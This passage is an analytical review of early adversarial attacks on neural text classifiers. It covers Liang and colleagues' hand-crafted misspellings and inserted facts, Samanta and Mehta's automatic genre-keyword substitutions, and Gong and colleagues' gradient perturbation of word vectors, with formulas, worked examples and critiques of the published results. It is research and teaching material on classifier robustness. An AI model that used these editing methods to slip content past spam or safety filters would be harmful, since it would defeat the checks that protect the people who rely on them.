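The second edit replaces a hot sample phrase with a common misspelling, or swaps a character for one that looks similar, such as the letter l for the numeral 1. The classifier labelled a description of the film *Maisie*, which included the phrase "a comedy film property", as Film with 99.6 percent confidence. Liang and colleagues replaced "film" with "flim", which they took from a list of common misspellings, and the label changed to Company with 99.0 percent confidence.

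Liang and colleagues used two gradients to check the misspelling before choosing it. A good change should raise the loss for the current category and lower the loss for the target category. Changing "film" to "flim" replaces i with l in the second position and l with i in the third. Because each letter is a one-hot vector, HotFlip estimates the change in loss from each replacement by subtracting the old letter's gradient from the new letter's. The gradients below are Liang and colleagues', and the estimates follow from them.

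| Swap | Film gradient, old letter | Film gradient, new letter | Estimated change in Film loss | Company gradient, old letter | Company gradient, new letter | Estimated change in Company loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i to l | −0.019 | 0.007 | +0.03 | 4.615 | −1.717 | −6.33 |
| l to i | −0.032 | 0.015 | +0.05 | 7.622 | −3.505 | −11.13 |

Both swaps push both losses in the right direction, and Liang and colleagues needed only the signs of the estimates. The estimated sizes are far from the true changes. Together the swaps should raise the loss for Film by about 0.07, but it rose by at least 4.6, since Film can have kept no more than 1 percent of the probability. The loss curve is almost flat when a classifier is this confident, so its slope there is a poor predictor of the loss further away.

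The table also suggests that Company was an easy target, because it was probably already the classifier's second most likely class. The Company gradients are all about 240 times as large as the Film gradients and have the opposite sign. This is roughly what would happen if the classifier gave Film a probability of 99.6 percent and Company nearly all of the remaining 0.4 percent.

### Removing a word

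The third edit deletes part of a hot sample phrase. Because deleting important words usually damages the meaning, Liang and colleagues removed only inessential ones, mostly adjectives and adverbs. In the description of *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, the only hot sample phrase was "seven-part British television series". Cutting "British" lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5 to 60.5 percent but did not change the label.

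Removal rarely changes a label by itself, so it is mainly used to reduce the number of insertions needed. For example, the classifier labelled a description of three historic roads in Boston as Building with 83.7 percent confidence. Liang and colleagues removed one phrase, modified another and inserted a forged fact about exhibitions of Navy aircraft. None of these edits changed the label alone, but with all three the classifier labelled the text as Means of Transportation with 88.7 percent confidence.

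### What the edits owe to watermarking

Liang and colleagues borrowed from natural-language watermarking, which hides a mark in a document's wording so that its owner can later prove ownership or detect tampering. Like attackers, watermarkers have to change a text without readers noticing. Topkara, Taskiran and Delp (2005) point out in *Natural Language Watermarking* that this is harder than hiding a mark in an image, for much the same reasons that text is harder to attack.

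In 2001, Mikhail Atallah and Victor Raskin of Purdue University presented a watermarking scheme that changes the grammar of selected sentences. In an example from Purdue News' *Purdue team develops watermark to protect electronic documents* (2001), "Ships in the vicinity may provide some additional assistance" becomes "Some additional assistance may be provided by the ships in the vicinity". The scheme can also insert a word such as "usually" or "generally" at one of the many places where a sentence can take it, according to *An Attack-localizing Watermarking Scheme for Natural Language Documents* (Gupta, Pieprzyk and Wang, 2006). Removing "British" from "British television series" also relies on the observation that sentences contain words they can do without.

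The inserted facts are more like the presuppositions used in text watermarking. A presupposition is information that readers already know or that the text treats as known. Vybornova and Macq (2007) argue in *A method of text watermarking using presuppositions* that a writer can include or omit one without changing the meaning of the sentence. The clause about YG Entertainment works in much the same way. Readers who know the company learn nothing from it, and others will probably take it as background.

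*Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing* (Atallah, Raskin and colleagues, 2002) describes an even closer parallel, a scheme built from three edits. Pruning removes information that the text repeats elsewhere, grafting copies information from one sentence into another, and substitution replaces or extends a phrase using a database of facts. In a news report on spy planes over Afghanistan, grafting adds "which they are attacking" after the country's name, and substitution can add a clause from the database naming the country's ruler.

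The attacker and the watermarking program also search in a similar way, editing text until a computation gives the desired result. The watermarking program uses a secret key to turn each sentence into a few bits. If these don't match the bits to be hidden, it edits the sentence and recalculates until they do. A sentence that has to carry two bits will match by chance one time in four, so a handful of alternative wordings is usually enough. The attacker's search is harder because random harmless edits rarely change a confident classifier's label, but the hot phrases make it practical.

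Earlier watermarking work also used misspellings and invented facts, though more crudely. Atallah and colleagues mention groups that hid marks by inserting spelling mistakes and even errors of content, and object that such methods degrade the text.

### The 26 altered texts

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on 26 pairs of original and target categories. All 26 altered texts fooled the classifier. Its average confidence was 98.1 percent in the original category before the alterations and 84.7 percent in the new one afterward. The altered texts contained an average of 2.5 insertions, 1.0 modifications and 0.6 removals each.

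These pairs came from only 14 texts. For the first 13 pairs, Liang and colleagues took one description from Means of Transportation, probably the Lionceau text, and moved it into each of the other categories. For the other 13, they took one random text from each of those categories and picked a target for it. The first group needed an average of 5.7 changes per text and the second 2.5. The first text may have been difficult, but the choice of target probably also matters. The first group had to include every other category, however remote, while each text in the second group had only one target, which could be convenient, such as Company for *Maisie*.

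The most striking examples, "historic" and "flim", are unusual because they are two of only four cases in which a single change was enough. Another of the four was a removal from a text that the classifier had labelled with only 84.6 percent confidence.

The result shows that such texts exist for all 14 categories, both as the starting point and as the target, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work. Even if we treat the 14 texts as a random sample, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate of about 81 percent. A person could also keep rewriting a text until the label changed, and Liang and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed, so the perfect score isn't comparable to the success rate of an automatic attack that gets one try at each of a thousand texts.

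### The test with 23 students

To test whether people would notice the changes, Liang and colleagues recruited 23 students from their university. Each student read 20 texts, ten of them altered, without knowing which. The students sorted the texts into the 14 categories and marked any place they thought someone had modified.

Readers chose the correct category for 94.2 percent of the originals and 94.8 percent of the altered texts. With 230 readings of each kind, the difference is only one or two readings. The study could easily have missed a true drop of three or four percentage points. A larger drop is unlikely, and there is little reason to expect one because the categories are so broad. A sentence about a film appearance won't convince anyone that an aircraft is a film. It is harder to alter a text without changing a reader's judgement when the label depends on tone, as it does in reviews.

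The students marked 240 places as modified, but only 12 of these were among the 594 real changes. They expected to find edits and evidently saw suspicious wording even in passages that nobody had touched. Liang and colleagues concluded that their changes are difficult to perceive.

The finding is impressive, but the conditions favoured the attack. The university is in Beijing, so most of the students were probably reading in a second language and were less likely than native speakers to notice an odd phrase or misspelling. They also seem to have read texts with fewer changes. If every student read ten altered texts, 594 changes come to about 2.6 per text, compared with 4.1 in the set of 26.

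### Why the attack still needed a person

A program computed the gradients, collected the hot phrases and checked whether a misspelling pushed the losses in the right directions. But a person had to decide which hot phrases would fit the text, find or invent a fact that contained them, and turn it into a clause that read naturally. The person also had to judge whether an adjective was inessential.

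Altering one text took 10 to 20 minutes. Liang and colleagues considered this acceptable for an attacker who needs only a few texts, such as a spammer with one advertisement to deliver. It is far too slow for adversarial training, which requires large numbers of altered texts. At 15 minutes each, altering every text in their training set once would take 140,000 hours, or about 70 years of full-time work. They named automation as future work for this reason and to find out whether large-scale attacks were possible.

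According to *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020), earlier watermarking schemes were also hard to automate because they used fixed rules that required extensive engineering as well as human input and annotation.

Later in 2017, Samanta and Mehta tried to reproduce the attack as a program and complained that Liang and colleagues had not clearly explained their rules for choosing and using phrases. Their version changed the classifier's label for only 0.64 percent of the film reviews in their test set and lowered its accuracy from 74.53 to 74.13 percent. They warned that their version might not match the original method.

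The figure may also be low because the classifier used word counts as input instead of letters. In one review, the program changed "vampire tale" to "vampire tael" and "winner" to "winer". A character-level network can misinterpret a misspelled word as something else, as it did with "flim", but for a classifier that counts words, a misspelling probably has little more effect than deleting the word. The changes in the program's published examples are mostly such misspellings and single words added or dropped, and they include none of the researched or invented facts that Liang and colleagues had written by hand.

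## Samanta and Mehta's automatic procedure

In Samanta and Mehta's attack, a program scores the words in a text, collects possible substitutes and applies three rules until the classifier's label changes. Nobody has to invent facts or judge which words are inessential. This let them attack a standard test set of 25,000 film reviews, whereas Liang and colleagues had produced 26 altered texts by hand. Samanta and Mehta later published a six-page paper, *Generating Adversarial Text Samples* (2018), at the European Conference on Information Retrieval.

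### Scoring the words

Samanta and Mehta first define a word's influence by deletion. Suppose the classifier gives a text s the label y. The program deletes the word w and looks at the label again. The score is

C(w) = p(y | s) − p(y | s without w), if the label is still y

C(w) = p(y | s) + p(z | s without w), if the label has changed to z

In the three-word review "extremely good film", "extremely" still scores 0.082. Deleting "good" changes the label to negative with a confidence of 0.599, so "good" scores 0.832 + 0.599 = 1.431.

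TextFooler's later formula gave "good" a score of 0.862, but this difference doesn't affect the ranking. When there are only two labels, both formulas rank words whose deletion changes the label above all other words, and they order the words within each group the same way. With three or more labels, the rankings can differ because TextFooler subtracts the new label's probability before the deletion.

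Scoring by deletion is slow. The film reviews come from IMDB, a dataset whose reviews average 215 words according to Jin and colleagues, so ranking the words in all 25,000 test reviews would take about 5.4 million queries. Samanta and Mehta therefore estimate the score from the loss gradient:

C(w) ≈ −∂J/∂n(w)

Here J is the loss and n(w) is the number of times w occurs in the text. The minus sign makes the score positive for words that support the label.

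The estimate is simple because the classifier's input is a list of word counts, so each word has a single derivative instead of a gradient vector that must be reduced to one score.

Word counts also let the attacker score the words in the review and all their possible substitutes with one gradient computation. The list of counts has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, including words that the text doesn't contain. Their counts are zero, but the loss still has a derivative with respect to each of them, which estimates the effect of adding the word once.

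The target classifier was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs. Its inputs were word counts, and neighbouring counts belonged to words that just happened to be next to each other in the vocabulary, so the network had little to find. This may be why it labelled only 74.53 percent of the test reviews correctly. A convolutional network that Jin and colleagues trained on the same dataset, using word vectors in the order the words appeared, reached 89.7 percent.

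### The candidate pool

For each word, the program builds a candidate pool from three sources:

P(w) = synonyms of w ∪ typos of w ∪ genre keywords

Candidate replacements for a word include its synonyms and any typos that are real words, such as "god" or "goods" for "good". This rules out "flim", the misspelling that had fooled the character-level classifier.

Genre keywords are the new idea. Some words are praise in one kind of film review and criticism in another. "Hilarious" is a compliment to a comedy, but in a review of a horror film it usually means that the film failed to frighten anyone. The idea can be written as an intersection of two sets. For a text with label y about a film of genre g, the useful words are

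D(y, g) ∩ D(z)

where D(y, g) contains the words typical of label y within that genre, and D(z) contains the words typical of the opposite label across all genres. "Hilarious" belongs to both sets when the text is a negative review of a horror film. Adding it should push the classifier towards "positive", while a reader who knows what the film is about will take it as mockery.

Genre keywords are a cleverer source of substitutes than synonyms because they are meant to affect the classifier and the reader differently. A synonym often pushes the classifier in the same direction as the original word. But genre keywords work only if the data has genres or similar sub-categories, and Samanta and Mehta say that their attack works best on such datasets.

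The 2019 survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* objects that building the pools takes a long time and that some of the highest-ranked words may have no pool. For example, a director's name can strongly influence a classifier but has no synonyms.

### The rules in order

The program finds the classifier's label for the text, scores every word and sorts the words from the highest score to the lowest. It then takes them one at a time:

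1. If the word is an adverb with a high score, delete it.
2. Otherwise, choose the candidate with the lowest score, which is the one that counts most against the current label. If the word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate before the word.
3. Otherwise, replace the word with the candidate. A genre keyword can replace a word only if both are the same part of speech.
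4. Ask the classifier for the label again. Stop if it has changed, and go on to the next word if it hasn't.

The rules are an attempt to turn a writer's sense of grammar into steps a program can follow. English sentences usually remain grammatical when an adverb is removed or when one is inserted before an adjective. A classifier that counts words would respond the same way if the adverb were at the end of the review, so the adverb's position matters only to the reader. The character-level classifier, by contrast, was unaffected by "historic" when the word was in the wrong place.

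Deleting an adverb is safe for grammar, but deleting one such as "never" or "hardly" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The rule also does not specify how high an adverb's score must be. Huq and Pervin, who restate the rules in their survey, say only that the adverb must be "highly contributing".

Some evidence also suggests that classifiers are more vulnerable to changes in other parts of speech than in adverbs. In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, Samadi and Sullivan (2024) made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB reviews and deleted ten random words from every copy. This fooled a convolutional network in 12,873 of the 99,000 cases. At least one deleted word was a noun in 81.7 percent of these successes, a verb in 77.5 percent and an adjective in 68.4 percent, while adverbs played a notably smaller part. They concluded that the classifier was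 most vulnerable to losing nouns and verbs.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because nouns and verbs are also more common than adverbs. If 16 percent of the words in a review are nouns, ten random words will include at least one noun more than 82 percent of the time, even if nouns have no effect on the classifier. Measuring influence would require comparing the successful deletions with the failed ones.

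The rules have two further gaps. As Huq and Pervin restate them, the program never checks that an edit has lowered the classifier's confidence before it moves on, whereas TextFooler makes a swap only if it lowers confidence. The program also always picks the most damaging candidate, even if a milder one would change the label. When several candidates would change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original. Samanta and Mehta acknowledged that their steps were heuristic, and thought it would be much better to modify whole sentences than to work word by word.

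### One review by hand

A slightly larger version of the word-count classifier can show all three kinds of edit. In this version, "good" adds 2.0 points, "moving" 1.5, "truly" 1.0 and "film" 0.1, and the classifier again subtracts 1 from the total. "Truly good film with moving scenes" therefore scores 4.6 − 1 = 3.6 points, which gives a confidence of 0.973 in "positive".

The derivative for each word is its weight multiplied by about 0.027 (1 − 0.973). This gives scores of 0.053 for "good", 0.040 for "moving", 0.027 for "truly" and 0.003 for "film", and the program takes the words in that order.

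"Good" is an adjective, so the program looks in its candidate pool. Suppose the pool contains the synonym "decent", with a weight of 0.7, and the typo "goods", with a weight of −0.1. The program picks "goods" because it has the lower weight, and substitutes it for "good" because it isn't an adverb.

"Moving" is an adjective too. Its pool contains the synonym "touching", with a weight of 1.2, and the genre keyword "painfully", with a weight of −1.2. "Painfully" is typical of bad reviews, as in "painfully dull", but it can be praise in a review of a sad drama. Because "painfully" has the lowest score and is an adverb, the program inserts it before "moving".

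"Truly" is an adverb with a fairly high score, so the program deletes it, and the label changes.

| Edit | Text | Points | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | truly good film with moving scenes | 3.6 | 0.973 |
| Replace "good" | truly goods film with moving scenes | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Insert "painfully" | truly goods film with painfully moving scenes | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Delete "truly" | goods film with painfully moving scenes | −0.7 | 0.332 |

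A reader would still take the result for praise. The second and third edits are good: "painfully moving" is natural English and arguably stronger praise than "moving", and the sentence doesn't need "truly". The first edit ruins the grammar, but the rules allow it because only genre keywords have to match the part of speech of the word they replace. If the program had used "decent" instead, the review would have had 0.1 points after the three edits, and the classifier would still have classified it as positive.

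### Results on film reviews and tweets

Samanta and Mehta ran the attack on the IMDB test set twice, with and without genre keywords in the pool. They compared it with their own reimplementation of Liang and colleagues' method, which they called TextFool.

| IMDB test set | TextFool | Without genre keywords | With genre keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack | 74.53% | 74.53% | 74.53% |
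| Accuracy after attack | 74.13% | 57.31% | 32.55% |
| Texts successfully altered | 0.64% | 42.76% | 90.64% |

With genre keywords, the attack changed the label of about 22,660 reviews, more than twice as many as without them. It also needed fewer edits, and produced more successful texts at any given number of edits per review. Without the keywords, the program could use only synonyms and typos, which often couldn't change the label, and some reviews have no adversarial version that satisfies the rules.

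The second dataset consisted of 20,050 Twitter entries that people had labelled by the gender of the account holder. Samanta and Mehta kept the 10,020 whose labels had the maximum confidence score, and used 8,016 for training and 2,004 for testing. They joined each tweet to the account's profile description and again counted the words. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 63.43 to 50.10 percent and altered 58.53 percent of the texts. They ran only one version of the attack on this dataset, so it provides no second test of genre keywords.

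Guessing a person's gender from a tweet is hard, and a classifier that is right 63 percent of the time is not much better than guessing. In *Gender Classification on Twitter Based on Feeds and User Descriptions Using Xlnet-Fasttext*, Alandeta and Suhartono (2024) counted 5,725 women and 5,469 men in what appears to be the same dataset before filtering, so always answering "female" would be right about 51 percent of the time. Their classifier, built on a much newer language model, reached 71.4 percent on tweets. A classifier with 63 percent accuracy is already wrong so often that an attacker has little to gain from fooling it.

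The weakness of the IMDB classifier probably matters less. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of the better convolutional network from 89.2 percent to zero on a sample of IMDB reviews by changing only 3.5 percent of the words. An attacker has many words to choose from in a long review, so a more accurate classifier is not necessarily harder to attack.

Outperforming TextFool means little, because TextFool hardly worked. One of the figures Samanta and Mehta report for it must also be wrong. They say it altered 0.03 percent of the 2,004 tweets, which is less than one tweet, but accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which would require altering about four. The 0.03 may be a fraction that should read 3 percent.

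### Mistakes that the attack corrected

The accuracies don't fit the usual idea of an attack, which makes a classifier mislabel texts it had labelled correctly. On IMDB, the classifier labelled 74.53 percent of the reviews correctly, but the attack changed the labels of 90.64 percent. The attack must therefore have changed the labels of some reviews that the classifier had mislabelled, amounting to at least 16 percent of the total. Because there are only two labels, these changes made the wrong labels right.

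Samanta and Mehta don't give the split, but it follows from their totals if every successfully altered text changed its label. Let a be the percentage of reviews that went from right to wrong, and b the percentage that went from wrong to right. Then

a + b = 90.64

a − b = 74.53 − 32.55 = 41.98

which gives a = 66.31 and b = 24.33. The second number is possible, since the classifier had mislabelled 25.47 percent of the reviews. The same calculation works for the other two experiments.

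| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Success rate on correctly labelled texts | Still correctly labelled after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, with genre keywords | 66.3% | 24.3% | 89.0% | 8.2% |
| IMDB, without genre keywords | 30.0% | 12.8% | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Twitter | 35.9% | 22.6% | 56.6% | 27.5% |

The last column excludes texts that the attack corrected. Such corrections are expected because the procedure tries to change whatever label the classifier gives, whether or not it is right. Wrong labels were also easier to change, probably because a classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. With genre keywords, the attack changed about 96 percent of the wrong labels on IMDB and 89 percent of the right ones.

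More than a quarter of the successfully altered IMDB reviews, and almost two fifths of the tweets, are not adversarial texts, because the changes moved the classifier from a wrong label to the right one. These corrections also raise the reported accuracy after the attack, which makes the attack look weaker than it was. If Samanta and Mehta had attacked only the reviews that the classifier labelled correctly, the classifier's accuracy would have fallen to about 8 percent instead of 32.55.

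### What the altered texts look like

Samanta and Mehta print three altered texts: a positive review of a vampire film, a negative review of a comedy and a tweet. Together the texts contain seven changes.

| Original | Altered | Kind of edit | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a real winner | a real whiner | noun for noun | intact | praise becomes an insult |
| an interesting 2 hours | an 2 hours | adjective deleted | broken | praise disappears |
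| vicious blood suckers | horrible blood suckers | adjective for adjective | intact | almost the same |
| plotless comedy | plotless funny | adjective for noun | broken | can still be guessed |
| a meaningful whole | a greatly meaningful whole | adverb inserted | awkward | criticism softens slightly |
| few and far between | little and far between | adjective for adjective | idiom broken | can still be guessed |
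| charger broke | charger damage | noun for verb | broken | can still be guessed |

"Horrible blood suckers" is the best of these examples. It shows what genre keywords can do, though "horrible" may or may not have been one of them. The word is typical of bad reviews, but readers expect vampires to be horrible, so they would not find the phrase odd or change their minds about the film.

"Whiner" is a typo that is also a real word, and it is a noun like "winner", so even a strict part-of-speech constraint would allow it. But the reviewer now calls the film "a real whiner", which is either an insult or nonsense. The review remains positive only because the reviewer later recommends the film to "all us vampire lovers". In a one-sentence review, the same edit would have removed the only evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

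Deleting "interesting" to produce "an 2 hours" breaks Samanta and Mehta's own rules, which allow the program to delete adverbs but not adjectives. The deletion also leaves "an" in front of a number. Either the program did something the description leaves out, or the example contains an error.

"Plotless funny" may also break the rules. If "funny" came from the genre keywords for comedies, it had to be a noun to replace "comedy". If it entered the pool as a synonym, the rules would have allowed it. Some dictionaries list "funny" as a noun, as in "the funnies", so a program that relied on one might have found a match. It is similarly unclear whether "charger damage" follows the rules, since "damage" can be a verb, but not one in the past tense.

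Inserting "greatly" before "meaningful" follows the insertion rule exactly. In the original sentence, the stories are "never elevated into a meaningful whole". With "greatly" added, the whole could be somewhat meaningful, but the sentence is still a complaint. TextFool did much worse with the same sentence by deleting "never", so that the stories "are elevated into a false meaningful whole". Samanta and Mehta's first rule would allow the same deletion if "never" had a high enough score.

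The original tweet reads "charger broke and phone died fletcher high snapchat", and its label is the gender of the person who wrote it. A reader cannot tell the writer's gender from the text, before or after the attack. The requirement that a reader keep the original label is therefore almost meaningless on this dataset, which makes it hard to say what counts as a successful attack on the tweet.

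Two of the three texts have at least one edit that anyone would notice on first reading, and the third has "real whiner" in its opening sentence as well as "an 2 hours". Three examples are too few to estimate how many of the 22,660 altered reviews are this bad, and Samanta and Mehta did not ask readers to judge the reviews.

### The similarity scores

Samanta and Mehta used spaCy, a text-processing library, instead of human readers to measure how similar each altered text was to its original. A score of 1 means no measured difference. The IMDB reviews averaged 0.9732 without genre keywords and 0.9164 with them, and the tweets averaged 0.972. They took these scores as evidence that the altered texts had kept their meaning.

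The scores can't support that conclusion. According to the library's documentation, spaCy's *Doc*, the default method averages the word vectors in each text and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. In a long review, a few changed words barely move the average. Suppose that all the word vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, so that no two words are related at all. If an attacker replaces k of the n words with new ones, the similarity is

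(n − k) / n

The vampire review has 63 words. Replacing any three of them with completely unrelated words would still give a score of 60/63, or about 0.95. Real word vectors tend to point in somewhat similar directions, which raises the score further.

A reversal of meaning can have even less effect. Miyato and colleagues trained vectors in which "good" and "bad" had a cosine similarity of 0.639. Under the same assumptions about the other words, swapping one for the other in a 63-word review gives an average of (62 + 0.639)/63, or 0.994. The average also ignores word order, so "greatly" would change it by the same amount wherever the program put the word.

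The drop in the average from 0.9732 to 0.9164 suggests that the attack makes larger changes when it uses genre keywords, as Samanta and Mehta acknowledge. But the two averages cover different reviews, because each includes only those that the attack managed to alter. The version with genre keywords succeeded on many reviews that the other version could not alter, and these may have needed more edits.

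### Retraining on the altered texts

Samanta and Mehta also tried adversarial training. They altered texts from the training set, retrained the classifier with them and tested it on both the original and the altered test texts.

| Dataset and source of the altered texts | Original test texts | Altered test texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFool | 68.14% | 68.08% |
| IMDB, without genre keywords | 78.81% | 78.21% |
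| IMDB, with genre keywords | 78.00% | 78.46% |
| Twitter, TextFool | 61.82% | 61.34% |
| Twitter, Samanta and Mehta's attack | 61.68% | 60.07% |

The classifier correctly labelled 32.55 percent of the IMDB reviews altered with genre keywords before retraining and 78.46 percent afterwards, which looks like a large improvement. Samanta and Mehta concluded from the small gap between the two columns that the retrained classifier generalised well.

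That conclusion depends on where the altered test texts came from. Samanta and Mehta don't describe a second attack on the retrained classifier. If they reused the texts that had fooled the original classifier, the result shows only that the retrained one can handle edits chosen to exploit the original's weights. An attacker would compute a new gradient from the retrained classifier and choose different edits.

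For example, retraining on the hand-altered review "goods film with painfully moving scenes", labelled positive, would raise the weights of "goods" and "painfully". The classifier might then label that text correctly, but the attacker would see the new weights in the next gradient and pick other candidates, perhaps "god" and some other adverb. Testing on the old text would not show whether this second attempt would succeed.

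The retrained classifier may have learned to recognise the attack. It did slightly better on the reviews altered with genre keywords than on the originals, even though the edits were supposed to make the reviews harder to classify. The program always pushes a text away from the label the classifier first gave it, so the substitutes it uses most often can indicate the correct label. A classifier that learns this pattern will do well on more texts from the same program without becoming better at classifying reviews in general.

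The rise in accuracy on the original reviews, from 74.53 to 78.00 percent, is also hard to interpret. Retraining with TextFool's output lowered the same accuracy to 68.14 percent, although TextFool altered fewer than 1 percent of the test reviews and presumably added few texts to the training set. If such a small addition can accompany a drop of more than six points, accuracy may vary that much between training runs, and the gain of 3.5 points could be chance. Repeating each run several times would have shown whether it was.

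However, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that adversarial training gave no additional robustness against its own attack, which also replaces words but uses a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of substitutes.

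## Perturbing word vectors and rounding to the nearest word

Samanta and Mehta's program relied on lists of synonyms, typos and genre keywords, which somebody first had to compile. Gong and colleagues wanted an attack that needed no such lists. The one they describe in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* has four steps:

1. Look up the vector of every word in the text.
2. Compute the loss gradient and move all the vectors at once, using a method designed for images.
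3. For each moved vector, find the real word whose vector is closest.
4. Read off these words in order as the new text.

Gong and colleagues expected the third step to leave most words unchanged. They expected the words that did change to be the ones that matter to the label, because image attacks usually move influential inputs further than others. They also expected each changed word to become a related one, because related words have neighbouring vectors.

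### Three ways to move the vectors

The first method is the fast gradient sign method. If v is a word's vector and ∇J is the loss gradient at that word, the moved vector is

v′ = v + ε · sign(∇J)

In a 300-dimensional space, this moves a word by about ε·√300, or 17ε, however much the word matters to the label, which undermines the first of the two expectations.

The gradient-value version keeps the sizes of the entries:

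v′ = v + ε · ∇J

Influential words now move further than others. A common variant divides the gradient by its norm over the whole text, so that ε is the total distance moved. Most gradient entries are close to zero, so Gong and colleagues needed much larger values of ε, from 15 to 100.

The third method, DeepFool, is an image attack from 2015 that looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. Suppose the classifier computes a score f that is positive for one label and negative for the other. If f were linear, the shortest step to the boundary would be

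r = −f(v) · ∇f(v) / ‖∇f(v)‖²

where v now stands for all the word vectors in the text joined together, and ‖∇f(v)‖ is the length of the gradient. Neural networks aren't linear, so the attacker takes this step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. If there are more than two labels, the attacker estimates the distance to each boundary and steps towards the nearest. Finally, the attacker multiplies the total movement by an overshoot factor, also written ε, to make sure of crossing. On images a factor of 1.02 is usually enough, but Gong and colleagues used factors of 20 to 50.

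### Why small movements disappear

The need for such large factors comes from the rounding. A moved vector v′ is closer to another word w than to the original v only if

(v′ − v) · (w − v) > ‖w − v‖² / 2

In other words, the movement in the direction of w must cover more than half the distance to w. If no word passes this test, rounding returns the original word and the perturbation has no effect.

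Suppose "good" is at (1, 0), "fine" at (0.6, 0.4) and "bad" at (0.2, 0.8), and the loss gradient at "good" is (−0.3, 0.4). The sign version moves "good" to (1 − ε, ε), along a line that passes through "fine" and then "bad".

| ε | Moved vector | Distance to "good" | Distance to "fine" | Distance to "bad" | Word after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.99 | good |
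| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.71 | fine |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.42 | fine |
| 0.7 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.14 | bad |

The word changes to "fine" when ε passes 0.2 and to "bad" when it passes 0.6. Rounding cancels a movement that stops short of the midpoint between two words and exaggerates one that just passes it, so an ε of 0.21 has the same result as an ε of 0.4. Direction also matters. If "great" were at (1.3, 0), it would be the closest neighbour of "good", but the attack would never reach it because the gradient points the other way.

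With the gradient-value version, "good" becomes "fine" only when ε exceeds 0.57. If the gradient were a hundred times smaller, ε would have to exceed 57.

For DeepFool, suppose the score at "good" is 0.1 and its gradient is (0.6, −0.8). The shortest step to the boundary is then (−0.06, 0.08). Multiplying this step by 1.02 changes the label in vector space, but the moved vector still rounds to "good". The word changes only when the factor exceeds 2.86.

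### The experiments

Gong and colleagues attacked convolutional networks trained on three datasets. One was IMDB, with each review cut or padded to 400 words. The other two came from Reuters news reports. Reuters-2 has two categories, acquisitions and earnings, and Reuters-5 has five: crude oil, grain, interest rates, foreign exchange and trade. They used GloVe word vectors, a public, case-sensitive set covering about 2.2 million words.

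Rounding is slow with a collection of this size, because finding the exact nearest word for every position in a 400-word review would take 880 million distance calculations. Gong and colleagues used an approximate search instead, which is much faster but sometimes misses the closest word.

They measured the classifier's accuracy twice, on the moved vectors and again on the text after rounding. These are the results of the sign version on IMDB, where the classifier had labelled 87.87 percent of the original reviews correctly:

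| ε | Accuracy before rounding | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1213 | 0.1334 |
| 0.35 | 0.1213 | 0.1990 |
| 0.30 | 0.1213 | 0.4074 |
| 0.25 | 0.1213 | 0.6770 |

Before rounding, the attack was equally effective with step sizes of 0.25 and 0.40. After rounding, the classifier still labelled more than two thirds of the reviews correctly at the smaller step size. The difference arose entirely during rounding, as the midpoint rule predicts.

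The constant accuracy of 0.1213 before rounding is one minus the original accuracy of 0.8787. On Reuters-2, the accuracy before rounding was 0.0146, which is also one minus the original accuracy of 0.9854. The attack evidently reversed every label, including the wrong ones, as Samanta and Mehta's did in many cases. The 12 percent of reviews that still count as correct are those the classifier had originally mislabelled. Before rounding, the attack succeeded on every review the classifier had labelled correctly.

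Rounding protected the classifier even more on Reuters-2. At an ε of 0.25, it raised accuracy from 1.46 to 96.80 percent, and at 0.40, accuracy was still 64.95 percent.

The gradient-value version was weak on IMDB. Even at an ε of 100, the classifier labelled 79.64 percent of the rounded reviews correctly. DeepFool had mixed results:

| Overshoot | IMDB, before → after rounding | Reuters-2, before → after | Reuters-5, before → after |
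|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55.7% → 83.0% | 44.2% → 67.7% | 11.6% → 40.3% |
| 30 | 55.1% → 72.3% | 44.2% → 52.4% | 11.6% → 22.2% |
| 40 | 54.7% → 66.8% | 44.2% → 49.1% | 11.6% → 16.4% |
| 50 | 54.5% → 64.2% | 44.2% → 47.2% | 11.6% → 14.0% |

DeepFool was far stronger than the sign version on Reuters-5 but far weaker on IMDB. At its most effective, the sign version left 58.8 percent of the Reuters-5 texts correctly labelled.

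DeepFool keeps going until the label changes, so before rounding it should have fooled the classifier on almost every text, yet about half the texts in the two-label datasets kept their correct labels. The attack may have worked in only one direction, for example from positive to negative, which would leave accuracy at about 50 percent on a balanced dataset. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, noticed a similar imbalance between classes when they used DeepFool and the sign method. The classifier may also explain the result, since Gong and colleagues trained a separate version for DeepFool on these two datasets, with a different output layer.

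A more serious gap is that the accuracies are reported without the number of words changed at each setting. The sign version's 13.34 percent accuracy is impressive if the attack changed only a few words per review, but it means little if the attack changed a hundred.

### What the new texts look like

Gong and colleagues printed nine altered texts, three for each method, and judged DeepFool's the best. DeepFool changed the fewest words. In one review, a book "was sooooooo cliché", and changing "cliché" to "TahitiNut" flipped the label. Only one word in 200 changed, but readers would easily notice it. "TahitiNut" looks like a username, and it was available only because the vocabulary had 2.2 million entries from the web. Gong and colleagues chose a large vocabulary because it offers more good substitutes, but it also contains a lot of junk.

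The gradient-value version produced a change that is nearly invisible and arguably worse. It flipped the label of a review by changing the score at the end from "4/10" to "7/10". This turns the reviewer's own verdict from negative to positive, so a reader might well change the label too.

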